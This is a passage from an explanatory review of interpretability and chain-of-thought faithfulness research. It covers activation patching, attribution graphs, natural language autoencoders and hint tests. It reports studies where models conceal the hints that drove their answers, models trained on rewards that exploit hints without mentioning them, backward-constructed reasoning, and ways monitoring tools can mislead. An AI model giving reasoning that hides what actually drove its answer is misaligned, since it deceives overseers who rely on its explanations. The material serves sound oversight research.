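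The second illusion affects activation patching experiments, in which researchers run a model on one input, save part of its internal activity, and insert that activity while the model processes another input. If inserting activity from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that part of the network seems to carry the landmark's location. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this reasoning can fail when researchers insert activity along only one direction.

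For example, suppose a model computes two internal numbers for each of two inputs. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs, so the model isn't using it to tell them apart.

- Activity on the Eiffel Tower: (1, 0)
- Activity on the Colosseum: (−1, 0)

Now the researchers patch along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the two. The inputs differ by 2 on the first number, and half of that difference lies along the diagonal, as the step (1, 1). Adding this step to the Colosseum's activity gives

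(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither input, and the output changes to "Paris". It changes because the patch switched on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use to produce the location. The first number only recorded which landmark it was, so the researchers are wrong to conclude that the diagonal carries the location.

Makelov and colleagues tested a real model on sentences where it has to supply the correct one of two names. An automatic search found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Similarly, they found that editing a model's weights can change its answer about a fact even if the fact was never stored in those weights, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

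Such results could also mean that the layer really carries the information in two directions whose effects normally cancel out, and that the patch disturbs the balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible, because their analysis predicts such directions in every layer that lies between two communicating parts. They don't reject patching as a method. On the same task, they found another direction, elsewhere in the model, that did carry the order of the names, and they confirmed it with further experiments on how the model used it. As a simple first check, a developer can compare the patched activity with the activity on ordinary inputs. In the example, the second number is 0 in both ordinary runs and 1 after the patch, which is a reason for suspicion.

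### What to report with a claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that anyone who publishes a finding about a network's internals should:

- state which behaviour and inputs it concerns, what kinds of explanation were allowed, and how errors were measured;
- report how much error remains even with the best explanation;
- report whether other explanations fit equally well, and if so, give all of them;
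- show how the result varies with seeds, datasets and choices in the analysis;
- compare it with null models and explain the choice of null;
- state whether the claim is about correlation, prediction or cause, and which alternatives remain open.

For autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues add that developers should train the three handicapped versions on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds and report the gap on each measure separately.

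The computing required is a poor excuse for skipping these steps, since several null models, such as shuffled labels or a single randomised block of layers, need no retraining. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas for later testing. That exemption is reasonable in a laboratory, but it should end once a company presents an exploratory result to the public as an account of how its model works.

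The paper acknowledges that the steps can't prevent a developer from defining the task to favour their preferred explanation. The steps only make that choice visible, so it helps to file the definition before running the analysis.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The Dallas and Austin example comes from a much longer paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) disclosed more about their method's limits than most developers do. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features active on one prompt, with arrows showing how the features affect each other and the answer.

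*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers draw an attribution graph. They first train a replacement model, which substitutes readable features for the neurons in the original. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the largest replacement produced the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. For each prompt they study, the researchers then add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. Because the corrections force this match, it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. The researchers then prune the graph, which removes about nine-tenths of its features and other elements and loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explains. People group the remaining features by hand and name the groups. The graphs don't explain why the model moves information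 from one word to another.

Lindsey and colleagues put their main disclosure near the start of the paper, before the examples. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the examples are successes, and so a biased sample, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also say that they used their own judgement to simplify the diagrams.

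A reader learns from this disclosure that the examples show what can happen inside the model, and that she shouldn't expect the method to work on a prompt she chooses herself. Without it, a long series of clear diagrams would suggest that the researchers can explain almost anything the model does.

The figure of a quarter is hard to use because Lindsey and colleagues don't give the number of prompts with it, and they say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. If they tried 20 prompts, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%. If they tried 400, it would be accurate to within about five points. How they chose the prompts also matters, since simple factual questions may be easier to trace than long conversations.

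"Satisfying" is also a judgement of plausibility. Readers can find a graph satisfying when it is wrong, or unsatisfying because the model's computation really is messy. The share of graphs judged satisfying would be more informative alongside the rate expected by chance. A network with random weights wouldn't answer "Austin", so a better baseline might be the real graphs with their feature names shuffled. A rate of 25% for the real graphs would be impressive if researchers who didn't know which graphs were shuffled found only 2% of the shuffled ones satisfying, but it would mean very little if they found 20% of them satisfying.

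The experiments on the original model are better evidence than the graphs. The researchers named and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features that lead it to say a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. The researchers point out that the way they apply the changes guarantees some of the agreement between graphs and experiments, so they give most weight to effects on the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues found an illusion in which the answer changes as expected but for the wrong reason. That is less likely here, because the California features that produced "Sacramento" were also active when the model processed an ordinary question about Oakland.

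Qualifications tend to disappear when other people retell findings. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model linked Dallas to Austin partly through Texas and partly through a shortcut, but the short version mentions only Texas. In another example, the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. The researchers found signs of this in about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the others or their tool had missed it. The summary "Claude plans its rhymes" is fair only if it includes "in about half of the poems examined."

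## Checking plain-language descriptions of a model's internal activity

Researchers must name the features in an attribution graph before readers can make much sense of them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) skips this step and describes a model's internal activity in paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), and the company has already used it to examine Claude models before release.

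### From numbers to text and back

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. An NLA describes one activation at a time, using two further models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
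2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers.
3. The training procedure compares the new list with the original activation and adjusts both models to bring the two closer.

The model under study doesn't change. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. The bars and the square mean that the two lists are subtracted number by number, and the squared differences added up. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, the same measure that researchers use for sparse autoencoders:

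FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no more accurate than using the average every time, and 1 means they are perfect. If using the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score measures only how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, so this doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of the NLAs' statements are true.

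The loss doesn't require the text to be readable either. To get readable English, the researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model reading each text would be "thinking about", and trained both models on its summaries. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

### Why readable text invites belief

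People who read a list of numbers know that they are interpreting it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives them finished sentences in the form people use to report their own thoughts. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that readers will therefore treat the sentences as testimony. They point out that the fluency comes from the summaries and the penalty, so it is no sign of accuracy. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the method "does speak for itself—literally", but warned further down that the descriptions can be wrong.

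This argument about readers is not based on measurements of them, and Ehsan and Riedl found that people can also trust unlabelled numbers too much. But the numbers in their study gave people only a general impression that the robot was intelligent. A sentence such as "the model suspects that this is a test" gives readers a specific belief about the model that they may act on.

### Which claims tend to be true

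A confabulation is a specific, confident and false detail in a generated explanation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA's description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions from the Opus 4.6 natural language autoencoder into separate claims and check each against the text Opus had been processing. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specifics. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

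The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage. Claims that appeared at several of these tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared at only one. Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations hold much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

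These findings cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be looked up in any text. The accuracy of those claims could be higher or lower than 24%.

### Confirming a description by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for independent evidence in their case studies. After Opus read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions of its activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, changing "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, subtracted one from the other, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activity at the line break.

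With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the experiment worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or be spread over several tokens.

The edit also contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change to the activity did, although the edit did not insert an odd number. This is better evidence, but the original tendency to give even numbers depended on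 small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found prompts there that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language. This case is the most convincing because the training data exists independently of the NLA.

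Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Claude's internal activity showed signs that it recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They object that it could represent how artificial the prompt looks, which would produce the same pattern, rather than a belief about being tested.

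NLAs are still useful for finding leads. Anthropic deliberately trained a hidden motivation into a model, then gave the model to automated auditors. Without access to the training data, auditors found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### Why a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld's main criticism is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being true. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to work from. If so, deleting the second claim doesn't change the score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class may hardly change it.

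Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The second NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although only 0.7% of its claims were true, compared with 7.6% for the first. The scores were probably close partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third NLA, trained on only the part of the summary about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

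Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but anyone reading the descriptions would be misled.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such private codes in all five standard training runs on toy models. They seem less important in the NLAs Anthropic has tested, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

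Dingeto also changed single claims in descriptions from a released NLA and measured the effect on reconstruction. The change made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the specific claims, though the test probably misses some that matter. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports a smaller experiment in which replacing all the names, numbers and quotations at once lowered the FVE by 0.219, while replacing topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. Both results can hold, because one wrong name may make little difference to the reconstruction even if ten wrong names make a large one. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that any single name is right.

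Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help someone tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several rivals with one or two details changed. Another language model, the ranker, ranked the accounts using only the NLA's description. A score of 0% means the ranker did no better than with descriptions from the wrong conversations, and 100% means a perfect ranking. It scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from.

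That comparison is slightly unfair to NLAs, since nobody needs an NLA to find out what a conversation contains. So Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which people can't tell from the conversation alone. A simple probe found this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Unsupported detail grows with training

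In three studies of NLAs, confabulation did not decline as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, even though deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) retrained NLAs on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. Zhang and Turner saw the same trend on Qwen, where the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

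In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. These percentages include claims that the text neither confirms nor contradicts, so they are not rates of false statements about the model's internal state. A language model that saw only the descriptions could still pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions contained a lot of information, mixed with invented detail. A false but related name can help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation, so training does not discourage it.

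### Three repairs

An ordinary reconstructor makes one best guess at the activation, so training can fail to reward a description that contains useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out east and west doesn't improve the best guess, because the possible directions average to zero with or without it. Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the same description now shows that the activation points north.

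| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA | Writing faults per description, ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. This is real progress, but most of the claims still lack support.

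After 500 rounds of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added 50 rounds that rewarded accurate descriptions, as scored by a language model. The share of true claims about the text rose substantially. Earlier, they had rewarded accuracy throughout training, and the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training wrote "likely university setting". A developer can therefore reduce the rate of false claims by making descriptions less informative.

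Their scoring also ignored claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. By surrounding those claims with correct details, the repair may make them more believable without making them more accurate.

Dingeto's approach, RECAP, changes the model under study by adding small predictors during training that keep chosen facts easy to read from the activations. In toy models, new NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, but a separate probe could catch the errors. It scored a random true claim higher than a random false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. The developer has to choose the facts in advance, so RECAP won't help detect a motive that nobody thought to look for.

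### Working rules for developers

Developers should read many descriptions, look for themes, and choose which tokens to use before seeing the results. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Depending on the model, the word appeared in the descriptions of only 14% to 27% of tokens. At the lowest rate, a developer would need to read the descriptions of 20 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once, and more if the descriptions of neighbouring tokens tend to omit it together. Finding no worrying theme at a few tokens is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

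Developers should check every claim a description makes about the input against the input itself, and publish the whole description with the errors marked. If they delete the false sentences, readers will see only correct details and claims that nobody can check, and will trust the uncheckable claims more than they should.

Developers should confirm any important description with a second method. The easiest is often to change the prompt and run the model again. For example, one description suggested that a model answered in Russian because the user mentioned vodka. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. To test a claim about what an activation does, a developer can edit the description, change the model's activity to match, and compare the effect with that of random changes. Šekrst and Geld suggest putting claims about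 an activation's purpose in a separate field and marking them as hypotheses until they pass such a test.

Finally, the developer should report the false-claim rate alongside the FVE, with separate figures for themes, names and details. These should be measured on a random sample of descriptions from the kind of text the NLA will be used on. Checking 200 independent claims of each kind gives each figure to within about seven percentage points. Claims from the same description are often wrong together, so it is better to take one claim of each kind from each of 200 descriptions. The developer should also publish a few randomly chosen descriptions, so that readers can see whether a low rate comes from accuracy or from vagueness.

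## Testing whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it added 36 and 59, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had calculated the sum along two parallel paths. One path added numbers near 36 and 60, which gave a rough total in the nineties. The other found the exact last digit, as if from a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and 95 was the only number that fit both results.

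The component for "6 plus 9" also does this job outside arithmetic questions. It is active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training on sums rewarded any calculation that gave the right answer, while the explanations in its training text described how people add, by carrying the one.

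Claude described its method after answering, so the description can't have produced the answer. A chain of thought (CoT) is a better candidate for an explanation because the model writes it before the answer. Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. But the question also stays in the input, so the model can get the answer directly from it without using the written steps. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, calls it naive to think that the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

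*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a right triangle to illustrate how a model's stated reasoning can fail to show how it got its answer. The shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, so the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. A model might write that the third side is 16 cm and then, without correcting this, add 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps. Or the prompt might contain the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model might answer 32 without saying that it took the number from the prompt.

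They call a chain of thought faithful only if each step matters to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the text includes every critical factor, and the steps are sound. The last condition is odd, since a model that reasons badly ought to show its bad reasoning. They accept that this condition isn't strictly necessary.

Many researchers rely on chains of thought without checking whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 out of 35 papers on medical AI.

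### The hint test

The most common test gives the model a reason for its answer that the experimenter controls:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint towards another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the answer moves to C.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

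If the professor's opinion changed the answer and the reasoning discusses only chemistry, the reasoning has left out what mattered most.

Turpin and colleagues ran a subtler version in 2023, which Barez and colleagues summarise. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their chains of thought, the models never mentioned the pattern and justified whatever answer they gave.

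In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Anthropic tested whether two models that write long chains of thought before answering mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints that included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

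Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. In one example, a hint pointed to fish as a cause of cancer, and the model wrote a long argument that fish increases the risk without mentioning the hint.

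A model's written steps can run in the opposite direction from the steps it actually took. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and colleagues' work in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. In its working, the model wrote a cosine of 0.8, which led to 4. The trace of its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to a value that would produce it.

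### Allowing for answers that would have changed anyway

A switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change the answer.

In an invented example, a developer finds 200 switches to the hinted answer, and 50 of the chains of thought mention the hint. The raw rate is 50/200 = 25%. (This has nothing to do with Claude's 25%.) The developer then repeats the experiment with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint, and 40 answers move to the option that the hint would have named. So the hint probably caused only about 160 of the 200 switches, and the corrected rate is

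50 / (200 − 40) = 31%

The 31% is the most favourable figure, because it assumes that none of the 40 chance switches came with a mention of the hint. If 10 of them did, only 40 mentions belong to the 160 switches that the hint caused, and the rate is 40/160, or 25% again.

Developers can also estimate the 40 from the hinted run alone, which takes less computation. With four options, answers that change from A by chance should move to B, C and D about equally often. If the hint named C, and 35 answers moved to B and 45 to D, chance would account for roughly 40 moves to C. This estimate is rougher because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

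Anthropic checked that the models had used the hints before it counted how often they mentioned them. Any developer who publishes this kind of rate should explain how it made this check, because a model that often changes its answers at random will look less faithful than it is if those changes are counted as hint use.

### Results from newer models

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, and the share that did ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Young counted every switch as an effect of the hint. The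 settings removed most of the randomness between runs, but some switches may still have been random, so some of these rates may be slightly too low.

How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints about how a grader would mark the question 78% of the time, and hints based on someone's opinion 54% of the time. When the hint was that the model itself had given a certain answer earlier, they acknowledged it 36% of the time.

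Young also searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the final answers may omit it simply because they are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, and someone who sees a summary of the reasoning may not either.

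Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. The 11 models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. But Mehta counted all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. In those trials the model had no influence to report, so GPT-5.2's score of 2% doesn't show that it hid the hint's influence.

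Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. This doesn't follow, because the hint was still in the conversation and the models could have found it when asked. Models also tend to report hints when asked about them. When Mehta told them in advance to look for hints and report any they found, they reported a hint in 68.2% of the trials without one. The same instruction got them to mention the hint in every trial that had one, but it lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow hints more often. Developers therefore can't fix the problem just by telling a model to disclose what influenced its answer.

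### What counts as a mention

DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39% of hints in Anthropic's 2025 test. In Young's 2026 test, it acknowledged 74.8%, or 94.8% with a different judge. The two tests also used different prompts and different versions of the model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judging. To measure the effect of judging alone, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases it missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

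| Model | Word search | Word search plus vote | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

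Most of the disagreement concerns hints based on someone's opinion. A typical chain of thought mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and ends, "I also arrive at B." The word search counts this as a mention. Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For this kind of hint, the second method classified 97.3% of the chains of thought as faithful, and Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% as faithful. The two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases, compared with the roughly 54% expected by chance at those rates.

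Young doesn't call any of the methods correct, and had no human judgements to compare them with. But the stricter question is better for someone who relies on the explanation. In all of these cases, the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion. A reader of "I also arrive at B" would conclude that the opinion made no difference, which is probably false.

Sonnet 4 can also be too generous. It counted a vague reference to the "expected format" of the answer as an acknowledgement of a hint hidden in the question's metadata. Weaker judges can be much worse. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a small language model that found only 31% of the real mentions of the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. It still agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but most of the chains of thought didn't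 mention the hint, so a judge could score well by nearly always answering "no mention". Zaman and Srivastava disclose this, and they got the same results when they repeated their main tests on cases without any of the hint's words.

### Cutting or replacing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning did not produce it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

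But a model's ability can also determine whether it passes this test. A strong model may answer an easy question correctly without any written steps, so cutting them changes nothing. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether this pattern holds for other models. As its title suggests, what looks like unfaithful reasoning may instead reflect a model's accuracy.

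Zaman and Srivastava used tests of this kind to challenge the hint test. They took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for one of the larger models. They also altered the model's weights to make it unlearn single reasoning steps. For one small model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. By these measures, many chains of thought that count as unfaithful under the hint test do contribute to the answer.

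They then separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. In what follows, p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The "old" reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the "new" reasoning is what it wrote when it had the hint but didn't mention it.

- direct effect = p(question with hint, old reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)
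- effect through the reasoning = p(plain question, new reasoning) − p(plain question, old reasoning)

Suppose p is 0.10 for the plain question with the old reasoning, 0.30 when only the hint is added, and 0.50 when only the reasoning is replaced. The direct effect is then 0.20, and the effect through the reasoning is 0.40. The new reasoning makes the hinted answer more likely even when the question doesn't include the hint.

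With hints from a professor, the effect through the reasoning was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With hints in the metadata, which state the answer, the direct effect was usually larger. At least with the professor's hints, then, the chains of thought influenced the answers and did not only justify them afterward.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that leaving out a hint can make a chain of thought incomplete without making it unfaithful, because a network's computation is too spread out to fit into a few paragraphs. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but an incomplete explanation can still mislead the reader. For example, a model might lean towards C because a professor favours it, write a chemical argument for C, and then answer C because of that argument. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the chain of thought would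 pass a test of whether it affects the answer. But a reader would still believe that chemistry settled the question, and wouldn't know that the model would have written a different argument if the professor had held a different opinion.

They also asked each question many times, to see whether the hint would appear in at least one of several chains of thought. With a professor's hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. That sounds reassuring, but if every attempt had the same 13% chance of a mention, the chance of at least one in 16 would be

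1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%

A user normally sees one attempt. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the rate at which a model mentions a hint in at least one of several attempts reflects incomplete reporting rather than luck, because this rate barely rose for metadata hints however many attempts they allowed. But the rate would also barely rise if the chance of a mention per attempt were very low. If that chance were 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be under 2%.

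### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point where a model's answer becomes fixed. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at various points in their reasoning and used three methods to predict the final answer: making the model answer immediately, training a probe to read the answer from its internal activity, and giving the text so far to another language model, which reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

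On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods could often predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

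On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning was performative on the harder questions too.

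A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as the untrained copy of BERT showed. Here the forced answers support the probe's result, because the model gave the same answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the performance, so most of the text after that point was unnecessary for the answer.

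Even on easy questions, some of the text was informative. Reconsideration or backtracking appeared about twice as often per step when the probe was less confident. On a Python question, the text first favoured the answer for an older version of the language and then mentioned the difference, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between such passages and changes in the probe's prediction across models and datasets, so a developer can't assume the answer changed exactly where the model wrote "wait, that's wrong".

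These results support the strongest argument for reading chains of thought, which is that if a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the steps must contain much of the work. Anthropic acknowledged that its hint experiments didn't test this, because the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. It suggested that a model might be unable to avoid revealing its reasoning on harder tasks.

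Anthropic's other results limit when this argument applies. The company trained Claude to make more use of its reasoning on difficult mathematics and programming problems. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Claude also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. The likely explanation is that a hint makes a hard question easy, because the model can copy the answer without working through the steps. Before relying on the argument from necessity, a developer has to check that the task offers no such shortcut.

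### Explanations that predict what a model will do

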